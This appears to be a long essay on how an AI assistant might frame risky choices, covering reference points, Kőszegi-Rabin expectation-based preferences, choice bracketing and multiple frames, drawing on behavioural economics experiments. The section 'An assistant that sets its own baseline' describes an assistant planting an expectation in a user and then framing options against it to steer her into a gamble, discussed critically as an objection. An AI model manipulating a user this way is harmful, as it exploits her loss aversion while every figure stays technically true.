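Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people should judge a public health policy by deaths from all causes, deaths from disease or deaths from the particular disease under study. A patient deciding about a drug faces a similar question. Suppose a drug lowers her chance of dying of a heart attack in the next ten years from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, and without it her chance of dying of anything in that time is 20 in 100. An assistant could truthfully say that the drug halves her risk of a fatal heart attack, that it raises her chance of avoiding one from 98 to 99 in 100, or that it raises her chance of being alive in ten years from 80 to 81 in 100.

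The chance of being alive is the closest equivalent to total assets. It makes the benefit look small, but it is the only one of these figures that would reflect certain harms. If the drug also caused one fatal bleed in every 100 patients, her chance of being alive would stay at 80 in 100, while the two statements about heart attacks would still be true. To give this figure, the assistant would need evidence about deaths from all causes, which trials are often too small or too short to provide.

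Many health outcomes can't be reduced to survival. The best choice for the patient with the worsening illness changed with the baseline. A final-state frame gives her only how far she could walk under each option. She could walk 500 meters without treatment, and with it she would have an even chance of walking 800 meters or 300.

The assistant still can't tell from those distances how much each result would matter to her. If the nearest shop is 400 meters away, a drop from 500 meters to 300 could leave her unable to do her own shopping, while a rise from 500 to 800 might change little. The assistant would have to ask what she wants to be able to do. Even then, she may compare every outcome with the 1,000 meters she can walk today, which none of her options will preserve.

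## Should outcomes be compared with what the user expected?

The patient with the worsening illness may come to judge outcomes against the 500 meters her doctors expect her to be able to walk, rather than the 1,000 she can walk today. She may then be relieved if the treatment leaves her able to walk 800. An assistant using an expectation-matched baseline would also compare outcomes with what she expected.

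*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) describes an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000. She is likely to feel this as a loss, even if $50,000 is more than she has ever earned. The paper also notes that a person who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go. Neither of them had the concert to begin with, so a baseline set at what people have now can't explain the difference.

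### The model in steps

Matthew Rabin, who also made the argument about small bets, developed the model with Botond Kőszegi. In it, a person gets two things from an outcome: the money itself and a feeling of gain or loss relative to what she expected. For modest sums, the money counts at face value. If she gets w and expected r, the outcome is worth

w + μ(w − r)

where μ, the Greek letter mu, converts a difference into a feeling. Suppose the feelings get the same weight as the money and losses count double. Then a $100 gain adds 100 and a $100 loss subtracts 200. The full model also allows these feelings to flatten out as the amounts grow, as in prospect theory.

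People often expect a range of results, so the model compares what a person gets with each result she thought possible and averages the gains and losses she feels. For example, someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain of 50 relative to $0 and a loss of 50 relative to $100. The model counts the loss double, as 100, so the average is −25.

The reference point r depends on when the user decides. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin distinguish choices made long before the outcome, such as most insurance purchases, from choices made just before it.

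### When the gamble becomes the expectation

Suppose Maya accepts the gamble and learns the result months later. By then she is used to the idea that she will either gain $4,000 or lose $2,000, so the gamble itself has become her expectation. Each row of the table is equally likely.

| What she gets | What she compares it with | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Gains $4,000 | Gaining $4,000 | 0 |
| Gains $4,000 | Losing $2,000 | +6,000 |
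| Loses $2,000 | Gaining $4,000 | −12,000 |
| Loses $2,000 | Losing $2,000 | 0 |

Her feelings of gain and loss from the gamble average −1,500. The gamble pays $1,000 on average, so it is worth 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 to her. She should take the sure $500, which is worth 500 because she gets exactly what she expected and feels neither gain nor loss.

For any gamble treated this way, every possible feeling of gain has an equally likely feeling of loss of the same size. Because losses weigh more, their sum is always negative, and it gets more negative as the possible results get further apart. Maya would prefer the gamble only if she weighed losses less than about 1.33 times as heavily as gains.

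### When the expectation came first

If Maya decides just before the result, or if the offer takes her by surprise, her expectation is already fixed. The next table includes only her feelings of gain and loss.

| Gain she expected | Sure $500 | Gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | −750 | Sure $500 |
| $2,000 | −3,000 | −3,000 | Either |
| $3,000 | −5,000 | −4,500 | Gamble |

If she expected $3,000, the sure offer leaves her $2,500 short, which counts as −5,000. Winning the gamble would beat her expectation by $1,000, and losing it would leave her $5,000 short, which counts as −10,000. The gamble's average is −4,500, which is better than −5,000, so she gambles. She would do the same with any expectation above $2,000, although the offer is the same. Other starting levels can also change her choice.

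Kőszegi and Rabin's full formula also counts the money itself. That favors the gamble by $500, so the tipping point falls to $1,000.

Their example is insurance. A person faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she expected to pay nothing, she goes without insurance, because a $100 loss feels less than twice as bad as a $50 one. If she had planned to buy the insurance, the $55 doesn't feel like a loss, and going without gives her an even chance of ending up $55 better or $45 worse off than planned. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she then buys it.

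Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person correctly predicts her situation and her own behavior, so she can't count on a plan that she would abandon when the time came. Maya still has two plans that she would carry out. If she has been planning to gamble, the gamble is worth −500 and switching to the sure $500 is worth −1,750, because she would be giving up the chance of $4,000 that she had expected. If she has been planning to take the $500, it is worth 500 and the gamble is worth 250. Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that she picks the better plan in advance, which is to take the $500.

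### What this default would get right

The best argument for this default is that it may match how the user will feel about the result. Suppose someone earning $45,000 has been told to expect $60,000 from her next job and then receives an offer of $50,000. An assistant using the status-quo baseline would describe the offer as a gain of $5,000. That is accurate, but it omits the $10,000 shortfall, which may be what she thinks about in her first month there. If she has already signed a lease because she expected the higher salary, the shortfall also has practical consequences.

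Using the status quo as the baseline can cause the opposite mistake with planned spending. A user who has budgeted for an insurance premium probably doesn't experience it as a loss, and telling her that she will "lose" $55 could discourage her from buying a policy she wanted.

The status quo and what the user expected are often the same, because people who aren't expecting a change expect to keep what they have. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that participants expected this in nearly all the experiments that seemed to show people judging outcomes against the status quo. The choice of default matters when a user has been expecting something to change, which is common among people asking about a job, an inheritance or a treatment.

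### Do people measure from their expectations?

Some evidence comes from the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants can sell a suitcase containing an unknown prize to a "bank". Kőszegi and Rabin cite an analysis by Thierry Post and colleagues, who found that contestants rejected better offers after a few rounds of bad news. This makes sense if they were still comparing each offer with what they had earlier hoped to win.

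Experiments disagree about whether expectations act as reference points. Two published in 2011 supported the idea. Abeler and colleagues tested how hard people work, and Ericson and Fuster tested whether people trade one item for another. Several later experiments found weaker effects or contradicted the idea. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments with new participants, including both from 2011. Only 11 of the 18 produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the new effects averaged 66% of the original size. It would be unwise to base a default on either 2011 experiment alone.

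*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone was loss averse, but some people give gains more weight than losses. A change in expectations should affect these people in the opposite way, so averaging the two groups can hide an effect that is present in both.

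In their first experiment, 500 participants transcribed rows of blurry Greek text. The researchers first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses from how many rows they would transcribe at fixed and uncertain rates of pay. Participants then chose how much to work under two arrangements. Both gave them a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a row and a 50% chance of receiving a flat payment regardless of their work. The flat payment would probably be $20 in one arrangement and nothing in the other.

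The flat payment doesn't depend on effort, so people who judge outcomes against what they have now should work equally hard in both cases. Someone who is loss averse and has come to expect $20 should work harder, because a small sum from transcribing would feel like a shortfall. A second experiment, with 1,024 people, tested the same idea with exchanges of goods.

About three-quarters of participants in each experiment were loss averse and one-quarter were not. Their attitudes in the first stage predicted how they responded to the change in expectations, with larger effects among the more loss averse. In one experiment, people who favored gains responded in the opposite direction, as predicted, but in the other they responded in the same direction as everyone else, only less strongly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter but probably aren't the only influence, and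 they list the status quo as another possible one.

The version in which the gamble becomes the expectation also has some support. *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) reports two experiments in which people were more willing to bear a risk when it was already their reference point, as the model predicts.

An assistant can't predict how a baseline will affect a user's choice just from knowing what she expected, because people weigh losses and gains differently. Counting feelings alone, someone who gives losses half the weight of gains values Maya's gamble at 1,125 more than the sure offer if she expected $500, but at only 500 more if she expected $3,000. A higher expectation therefore makes the gamble less attractive to her but more attractive to Maya.

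### Whose expectation, and from when?

An assistant can look up a user's balance, but it would have to ask what the user expected or guess. Many users won't have a figure in mind, and those who do may give the one they hope for or fear rather than the one they expect.

People can also feel the loss of something they have stopped expecting. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who learns, five minutes beforehand, that she won't receive a $100 payment she has long expected. She changes her belief at once, but still feels the loss when the five minutes are up. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory doesn't specify how long a new belief takes to become the reference point. If Maya was counting on $3,000 last month and has since learned not to expect it, she may accurately tell an assistant her current expectation but still compare the outcome with $3,000.

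Maya's expectation may also be unreasonable. The gamble pays $1,000 on average and the sure offer pays $500, so neither option justifies counting on $3,000. The model rules out this kind of mistake by assuming that people predict correctly, but an assistant that adopts whatever figure the user gives does not. This matters for Maya because, under the full formula, expecting a single figure leads her to gamble only if that figure is above $1,000, the gamble's average payout.

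The assistant could first correct the user's expectation by telling her what the gamble pays on average, and then use the corrected figure as the baseline. But if her feelings lag behind her beliefs, that figure won't match how she will feel, and matching her feelings was the main reason for comparing outcomes with her expectation.

### An assistant that sets its own baseline

The most serious objection is that the assistant can create the expectation it then compares outcomes with. Suppose the broker's assistant tells Maya on Monday that half of the clients who take this gamble make more than $3,000, which is true because half of them gain $4,000. She starts to think of $3,000 as a normal result. On Tuesday the assistant asks what she was expecting, and she says $3,000. It then tells her that the sure offer would leave her $2,500 short, while the gamble has an even chance of beating her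 expectation by $1,000 or falling $5,000 short. Every number is correct, and because she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she takes the gamble.

Checking whether the baseline matched Maya's expectation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it did match. The assistant had supplied the expectation the day before.

Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who use this technique. The dealers "throw a lowball" by promising a very low price, then raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of owning the car. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper who is sure she will buy it for $60, but the price at the shop turns out to be higher. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's formulas, with feelings weighted as in Maya's case, she will pay up to $120 because going home without the shoes now feels like losing them. The trick has limits because paying far more than the promised price also feels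 like a loss.

An assistant could have a similar effect unintentionally. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models an algorithm's recommendation as the decision-maker's reference point, so that doing worse than the recommended action would have done matters more than doing better. This is a plausible assumption, not an experimental finding. If an assistant recommends the sure $500 and Maya comes to expect it, the gamble is worth −750 to her and the $500 is worth 0. If it recommends the gamble instead, she might plan on taking it and, according to the model, would then do so, so either recommendation could look well judged afterward.

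Restricting the baseline to expectations the user had before the conversation would only partly help. Maya may have got her $3,000 figure from the broker's advertisement and may not remember where she got it.

### Would people stand by it?

People might base their choices on what they expected without wanting to. Whether an assistant should by default compare outcomes with the $3,000 Maya expected depends on whether she would still want that comparison once she saw that her expectation was the reason she was gambling.

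Whether to compare the outcome with the figure she expected probably depends on where that figure came from. If she needs $3,000 for a deposit on a flat and has given notice on her old one, falling short has real consequences, and she may well stand by the comparison. If she saw the figure in an advertisement, she would have much less reason to. Some of the Cornell students kept comparing their results with an option they had turned down, even after reconsidering, but they could actually have chosen that option.

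Some of the model's implications would be hard to endorse. Under the formula above, a lost dollar counts 1.5 times as much as a gained one once the money itself is included. To raise that ratio to the usual two, feelings about losses have to count three times as much as feelings about gains. With that weight, a free 10% chance of winning $1,000 is worth −$80 if the person knows about it long enough in advance, because the likely disappointment outweighs the hope. Most people would surely take a free ticket. Kőszegi and Rabin do see some sense in the idea, and cite a suggestion by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein that a small chance of release could make a prisoner worse off by making it harder to bear staying in prison.

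Kőszegi and Rabin are more confident that their model describes behavior than that it measures well-being. People adapt to changes sooner than they expect, as the students who lost $3 did. They also tend to consider one risk at a time, and may worry about a loss that a gain elsewhere will soon cancel. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore suspect that a person's true welfare is closer to the value of the money itself. If so, an assistant that described every outcome as a success or a disappointment would draw attention to feelings that tend to fade.

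The experiments described here tested only whether choices changed when expectations did, and none asked participants whether they wanted to compare outcomes with their expectations. A direct test could give people different figures for what others typically earn, let them choose between options like Maya's, and then reveal that the figure was picked at random. Each person would see what the other figure might have led her to choose, and could then keep or revise her answer. The test would also need people whose expectations came from their own plans, since someone may readily drop a number a researcher gave her but keep one she had budgeted around.

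## Should the choice be shown together with the user's other risks?

With any of these baselines, an assistant can describe Maya's gamble alone (a narrow frame) or together with her other risks (a broad frame). The difference matters because a gain on one risk can cancel a loss on another. Researchers call the way people mentally group choices "bracketing", so someone who considers each choice separately brackets narrowly.

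### Two reasonable answers that waste $10

In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to look at two decisions and then choose an option in each.

| Decision | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second | C: lose $750 | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing |

Most people (73%) chose A and D, taking the sure gain and gambling to avoid the sure loss. Only 3% chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case, so B and C dominate A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered the two combinations as single gambles, everyone picked the better one.

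People go wrong because the value curve bends. A sure $240 feels better than a 25% chance of $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 feels less bad than a sure loss of $750. Each choice is easy to defend alone, so a user who asked an assistant about them on different days could get two reasonable answers and end up with the worse pair.

The mistake is less common with real money. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) describes a later version by Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants' choices affected their pay. In that version, 28% chose A and D and 11% chose B and C.

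### Five offers like Maya's

Suppose Maya's broker will make her the same offer five times this year, and the five results are independent. If she gambles every time, her total depends on how many gambles she wins.

| Gambles won | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | −$10,000 |
| 1 | 5 in 32 | −$4,000 |
| 2 | 10 in 32 | +$2,000 |
| 3 | 10 in 32 | +$8,000 |
| 4 | 5 in 32 | +$14,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | +$20,000 |

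She loses money overall in 6 of the 32 cases, about 19% of the time, compared with 50% for a single gamble. The average total is a gain of $5,000. Counting losses double lowers the value to about 4,060, still well above the 2,500 from five sure gains. She should therefore gamble all five times, although each gamble alone is worth 0 to her. Someone would have to weigh losses more than about 3.7 times as heavily as gains to refuse the set, while a weight above 1.5 is enough to refuse one gamble.

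If the five gambles all win or all lose together, Maya has an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000. Counting losses double, that is worth 0, so she should take the sure gains. Her best choice therefore depends on how likely the gambles are to win or lose together, which isn't given in the offer. If a single event, such as a market crash or boom, might decide all five results, and they are otherwise independent, she should gamble only if the chance of such an event is below about 38%.

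Many financial risks have common causes. If all five gambles depend on share prices, a table that treats them as independent misleads Maya about her combined risk, even though it describes each gamble correctly.

### One gamble and the risks she already has

Maya may never receive a second offer, but she probably has other risks. Suppose she also owns shares that are equally likely to gain or lose $10,000 by the time the gamble pays out. The table shows the value of each combination with losses counted double.

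| What she holds | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Shares and the sure $500 | −4,250 |
| Shares and a gamble that wins when they fall | −2,000 |
| Shares and an independent gamble | −3,500 |
| Shares and a gamble that wins when they rise | −5,000 |

Once she counts the shares, she should prefer the independent gamble to the sure $500. The shares will probably leave her well up or well down, so the $2,000 changes the size of a gain or loss she would have had anyway. Ellis and Freeman argue more generally that because everyone faces other risks, someone who took them into account would show little loss aversion over moderate stakes.

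The table also shows the value of hedging, which means taking a risk that pays off when another one goes badly. People tend to undervalue insurance, the most familiar hedge, when they consider it separately from the risk it covers. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, asked participants how much they would pay for lotteries such as an even chance of €10. In some rounds, participants already held a bet that paid €10 if and only if the lottery didn't, so buying the lottery guaranteed them €10.

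Someone who dislikes risk should pay less than €5 for this lottery alone and more than €5 when it removes a risk. But the participants who were least willing to take risks on the lottery alone also spent the least on it when it served as insurance. They seemed to treat the insurance as another gamble.

Reminding people of their other risks can change their choices. Zheng and Zhou cite a study by Luigi Guiso, who asked people whether they would accept a hypothetical gamble with an equal chance of winning €180 or losing €100. People he first prompted to think about the uncertainty in their earnings were significantly less likely to reject the gamble.

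### Samuelson's lunch bet

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought this was inconsistent.

He reasons backward from the last bet. If the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, he would refuse the hundredth however the first 99 turned out, so 100 bets must be worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Anyone who judges outcomes by total wealth, maximizes expected utility and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth must therefore refuse the whole series.

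The series is attractive because the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300, but it raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Similarly, Maya could lose $10,000, a quarter of her savings, on five gambles but only $2,000 on one. If, instead of repeating her original gamble, the broker divided it into five independent ones, each a fifth of the size, she could still lose no more than $2,000, but her chance of losing anything would fall from 50% to 19%. If she counts losses double, that version is worth about 810 to her, more than the sure $500.

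Samuelson's argument depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every level of wealth. If he would accept it once he was a few thousand dollars richer, he could consistently refuse one bet and accept a hundred. *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* (Moher and Koehler, 2010) cites several papers that defend this kind of choice. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that bracketing is irrelevant only for people who value two things together at exactly the sum of their separate values. People who care only about average payoffs fit this description. So do people whose caution never changes with wealth, as long as the risks are independent, and these are the people Samuelson's argument applies to.

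The argument also doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Samuelson thought it was accepting the series, but Rabin's later argument about small bets suggests that refusing the single bet is harder to defend.

Maya's doubled-loss rule measures gains and losses from a reference point, so Samuelson's proof doesn't apply to her. She could still change her mind during the series. If she keeps counting from her savings at the start of the year, she will find the fifth gamble at least as good as the sure $500, whatever happened in the first four, but if she counts from her latest balance, she will refuse the gamble. If an assistant showed her the whole series in January and then described each gamble as a change from her current balance, it would undo its own broad frame.

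### What happens when people see the totals

In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) reported that people sometimes reject a gamble they can play once but accept it if they can play it repeatedly. When the researchers singled out one gamble from a larger group, people tended to judge it alone. Physicians also chose differently when they considered one case at a time than when they took a broader view.

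In 1999 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler tested whether people choose differently when the totals are calculated for them. They described the same series of favorable gambles either in words that gave the number of plays or as a chart showing the chance of every total. Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, repeated this experiment with 144 people online and added unfavorable gambles. In one of the favorable gambles, people could take a sure $3 or play 90 rounds that each paid $0.75 one time in ten and otherwise cost them a cent. The table shows how often people chose the gamble over the sure amount.

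| Type of gamble | Described in words | Shown as a chart of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Gains money on average | 33.7% | 72.2% |
| Loses money on average | 41.9% | 8.3% |
| Can only lose money | 42.8% | 11.1% |

The chart therefore led people to accept more of the good gambles and fewer of the bad ones, which is what an assistant's frame should do. In a second experiment, 291 people each saw only one format. Acceptance of the good gambles rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, and acceptance of gambles that lost money on average fell from 41.7% to 12.0%.

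A third group in that experiment saw the words plus a picture of every play, with colored dots for the chances of winning and losing. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the words. So telling Maya that she will face five of these gambles is probably not enough, and the assistant would need to work out the totals for her.

Which totals a chart shows can also affect people's choices. Most of the charts left out any total with a chance below 1%, as Benartzi and Thaler's had. With one such chart, 77.1% of people chose the gamble, compared with 64.6% when Webb and Shu showed every total for a favorable gamble. A broker that wanted clients to gamble could leave out the unlikely totals too and say it was simplifying the chart.

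Webb and Shu call a choice optimal if it has the higher average payoff. This standard is reasonable in their experiment, where the sure gain was only about half the gamble's average payoff, but it makes no allowance for sensible caution. Only ten participants had the chance to play one of their choices for real, and only for favorable gambles.

### Risks that are not copies of each other

A broad frame may help less when the risks differ, as a person's job, shares and health do. Moher and Koehler gave students 100 cents at a time to invest in a gamble with a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Students who saw three identical gambles at once invested more than students who saw them one at a time. But when the chance of winning varied from 30% to 37%, seeing three together made no overall difference. Students invested less if they saw the three together and were also told their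 total earnings from them than if they saw only the separate results.

The effect also disappeared when students chose between a sure $60 and a gamble, even when the gambles were identical. Moher and Koehler suggest that people can easily picture one win covering two losses in three identical gambles, but find this harder when the gambles differ. The students with varied gambles had to combine the chances themselves, so the result doesn't show that a chart of the combined chances would fail. Each experiment had fewer than 90 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

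Combining risks can even make a good risk less attractive. Moher and Koehler cite a 2001 paper by Thomas Langer and Martin Weber in which people saw some mixed groups of lotteries as less risky when they considered each lottery separately. The value curve can produce this result when losses are rare and large.

Suppose a bond has a 98% chance of gaining $100 and a 2% chance of losing $1,500. Under a typical value curve (amounts raised to the power 0.88) with losses counted double, one bond is worth as much as a sure $50. Five independent bonds together are worth a sure $228, or about $46 each. Someone offered a sure $48 in place of each bond would therefore accept the bonds one at a time but refuse them as a package of five. This happens because the five bonds usually gain $500 in total, which feels like less than five separate gains of $100. Combining the bonds also lets gains offset part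 of any loss, but losses are too rare for this to make up the difference.

The doubled-loss rule has no bend, so combining risks can never make them look worse under it than evaluating them separately and adding the values. An assistant that relied on this rule would miss cases like the bonds.

### From the laboratory to an investment account

The same question arises when investors decide how often to check their returns. A fund that rises in most years will still fall in many months, so a loss-averse investor who checks it monthly will see more losses than one who checks yearly, and may invest less. Economists call this myopic loss aversion. In 1997 Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found that students who saw their results and chose their investments once every three rounds put more money into a risky asset than students who did so every round.

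*Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this works with real funds. The researchers gave each of 597 American adults $325 to divide among US shares, international shares, bonds and a money market fund, and paid them whatever the portfolio was worth a year later. Participants differed in whether they saw their returns every week or every six months, whether they saw one figure for the whole portfolio or one for each fund, and whether they saw a history of one-year returns or of five-year returns. Some could also look up the past returns of any mix of funds.

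None of these broader views significantly increased the share of money in stocks, and the experiment was large enough to rule out increases of more than 2 to 4 percentage points. Like Benartzi and Thaler, Beshears and colleagues found that longer histories led people to buy more US shares. But people also bought fewer international shares, so the total didn't change. Showing people either a narrow or a broad history raised their investment in stocks by 11 to 12 points compared with showing none.

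A second experiment suggested why. Beshears and colleagues reproduced the original effect with Gneezy and Potters's asset, which either gained 250% or lost everything, but not with one that gained 25% or lost 10%. The effect also disappeared when participants had to wait weeks for their results, as investors do.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) disagree in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*. They ran online experiments on students at two universities, with far more participants than most earlier studies, and varied the size of the returns, the length of the investment and whether returns compounded. In every version, including the one with gains of 25% and losses of 10%, students took more risk if they decided and saw results less often.

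Schwaiger and colleagues' calculations suggest one reason why other studies may have missed the effect. For an investment of 100 in Gneezy and Potters's asset, their version of prospect theory gives a value of −2.2 when people consider one round and 4.3 when they consider three. With the smaller returns, the values are about −0.3 and 0.6. The broader view still changes the choice, but the difference in value is so slight that a small study could easily miss the effect. They also point out that Beshears's team changed the size of the returns and the compounding together, so it is hard to tell what each change did.

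Both teams' results could be right, because a student who waits a few minutes for the next round differs from a saver who waits months. The year-long test is more realistic, so it is the better guide to what would happen if a fund's assistant reported returns less often. The effect in that test was at most a few points, much smaller than in experiments where people saw a chart of totals for a gamble.

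### Do people combine their risks unprompted?

People mostly don't combine a choice with their other risks on their own, which is why the assistant's frame matters. Ellis and Freeman gave people decisions in several parts, with pay that depended only on the sum of the parts. Someone who brackets narrowly makes the best choice within each part, whereas someone who brackets broadly makes the choices that give the best total. Across three experiments in the published version (Ellis and Freeman, 2024), 40 to 43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16% with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how easy each pattern is to fit, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* classifies 74% of people as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as something in between.

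Other recent experiments find more people who partly combine their risks. Zheng and Zhou estimated how much each participant ignored risks they already had. Many were at one extreme or the other, but a substantial share only partly ignored them. De Giorgi, Omar and Post (2026), in *Analyzing Individual Bracketing Behavior in Risk Aggregation Tasks*, found that most people combined pairs of gambles partially and inconsistently, even with real money at stake. They conclude that this looks more like inconsistency than a deliberate way of saving effort. The experiments used different tasks, which may explain why they found middle groups of different sizes. In all three, only a minority reliably considered all the risks together.

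### Would people stand by the broader view?

The strongest evidence that a broad frame matches what people prefer on reflection comes from the pair of decisions in which most people wasted $10. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts, nobody chose the worse combination, which is hard to defend because it pays less whatever happens. For choices like these, an assistant should add up the amounts whenever it knows about both decisions.

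One of Ellis and Freeman's experiments supports this view. They told participants exactly how much money each combination of imaginary goods would earn, so narrow bracketing could only reduce their earnings. Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing may be a shortcut people use because they don't know how to combine their choices or don't realize how much doing so would help.

Maya's choice is different because neither of her options dominates the other. The five gambles pay $2,500 more on average than the five sure gains, but they could lose her $10,000. In Webb and Shu's first experiment, the same people chose differently when they saw the totals, but the experiment doesn't show which choice they would keep after noticing the conflict. When the Cornell students reconsidered, they resolved many conflicts between their single choices and their complete plans, but none of the frames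 reliably matched their final choices. *Narrow Bracketing and Rationality* (Dong, 2025) registers an experiment that will compare how consistent people's choices are in two frames and estimate the effect on their welfare.

Some people may also bracket narrowly on purpose, to control themselves. According to Zheng and Zhou, a 2019 study by Alexander Koch and Julia Nafziger found more consistent evidence for this explanation than for limited mental capacity. A user who turns down every bet because she used to gamble too much has a good reason to judge them one at a time, and a chart showing that a hundred bets would probably pay off could undermine her rule.

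The way results are reported also matters. Suppose Maya accepts the five gambles because of the totals, but the broker's app announces each result separately and she feels each loss at double strength. On average, those feelings add up to 0, compared with 2,500 for the sure gains. If her loss aversion is a preference, the broad frame has led her to a worse year, but if it is a mistake, the frame has earned her $2,500 on average. An assistant that shows her the total beforehand should therefore also report the results as a total, as long as she can still look up each one.

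### How much to include

A complete broad frame would include every risk in Maya's life, which no assistant could know. In the theoretical model in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026), any grouping that matters can lead to dominated choices unless it combines everything, but broader groupings make those choices easier to avoid. This suggests that an assistant can help by adding one important risk, even if it leaves out the rest.

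The assistant could start with risks the user has mentioned and work out whether each would change the choice. It could include Maya's shares, which would change it, and leave out a possible $50 parking fine, which would not. It would also need to say what it assumes about how the risks move together, because this assumption can decide the answer. If the assistant doesn't know how they move together, it could say that the chance of losing money over five offers is 19% if the gambles are independent and 50% if they rise and fall together.

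Future offers need more care than existing risks. Showing Maya five gambles when she will get only one would mislead her, because she can't average her loss over offers that never come. A broker could mislead clients in the same way by showing each of them the results of a hundred trades, most of which they will never make. Even when the offers are real, the user has to be able to withstand early losses. If Maya needs the first $2,000 for rent, a good average over the year won't help her pay it.

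A broad frame can also reveal danger. The user in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark who was considering putting $8,000 into a friend's startup might work in the same industry as the startup. A downturn could then take their investment and their salary at once, which a description of the startup alone would not show. Pointing out this kind of shared risk is probably the most useful broad frame an assistant can offer, and it only requires knowing which industry the user works in.

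When a patient asks about an operation, the risks to combine are her own, such as the chance that her heart condition will complicate the anesthetic. A doctor who treats hundreds of patients can reasonably think about their results as a total, but a patient has the operation once. She can use other patients' results to estimate her chances, but their good results can't make up for a bad one of her own. The physicians in Redelmeier and Tversky's study chose differently when they took a broader view, although later experiments comparing decisions for one patient with decisions for many mostly found no difference.

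## Should the assistant show several frames side by side?

Each default considered so far commits the assistant to one description of the options. A user who would have chosen differently after reading another never finds out. The assistant could instead give Maya several descriptions at once:

"You have $40,000 today, and you can either gain $500 for certain or take an even chance of gaining $4,000 or losing $2,000. You would then have either $40,500 for certain or an even chance of $44,000 or $38,000. Compared with taking the $500, the gamble would leave you either $3,500 better off or $2,500 worse off."

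If she would gamble whichever of the three frames she read, she can be fairly sure that the wording isn't determining her choice. If she prefers the gamble when she reads the totals but the $500 when she reads the changes, she has learned that her preference isn't settled.

### Where the idea comes from

Kahneman and Tversky recommended something like this in 1984. They wrote that people who are confident about a choice might still choose differently in another frame, so it is good practice to test a preference by deliberately framing the problem in more than one way. They credited the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In a 1980 chapter on measuring changeable values, now online as *Knowing What You Want* (2011), the three called it "an article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out.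 If people did have such opinions, one careful question would be enough to learn what they prefer.

Kahneman and Tversky's theater problem shows how a second frame can help. They asked 200 people to imagine arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket, and 46% said they would buy another. Of 183 people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way in, 88% would still buy a ticket. Other participants answered both versions. Those who read about the lost cash first were significantly more willing to replace a lost ticket, but reading about the lost ticket first didn't change people's answers about the cash. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that seeing both versions had helped people realize that it makes sense to think of a lost ticket as lost cash, but not the reverse.

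In the disease problem, by contrast, people who reread both versions still wanted a different programme in each. Showing two frames can therefore resolve a conflict between someone's choices or only reveal it.

### Does the framing effect disappear?

Most experiments on combined wording give each person one description that states the good outcome, the bad outcome or both. When a description states both, the researchers can still vary which comes first. If the order makes no difference, the framing effect has disappeared.

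In *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, Gamliel and Kreiner (2013) asked 155 people at an Israeli train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read that 85% of his students pass the first time, some read that 15% fail, and others read both figures, in either order. In *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, Kreiner and Gamliel (2015) ran a similar test online with 400 people, who judged ground beef (80% lean or 20% fat) and a basketball player (who makes 70% of his free throws or misses 30%). Half of the descriptions were recordings.

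The table gives the size of the framing effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| What people judged | Only one outcome mentioned | Both mentioned, in either order |
|---|---|---|
| Driving instructor, in writing | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Beef and basketball player, in writing | 0.93 | 0.16 |
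| Beef and basketball player, recorded | 1.18 | 0.09 |

Kreiner and Gamliel describe their later result as a replication of the earlier one, but mentioning both outcomes barely reduced the framing effect at the train station and almost eliminated it online. The train station groups had only about 40 people each, so the 0.52 measured there could easily be off by 0.4, and the two results may differ mostly by chance.

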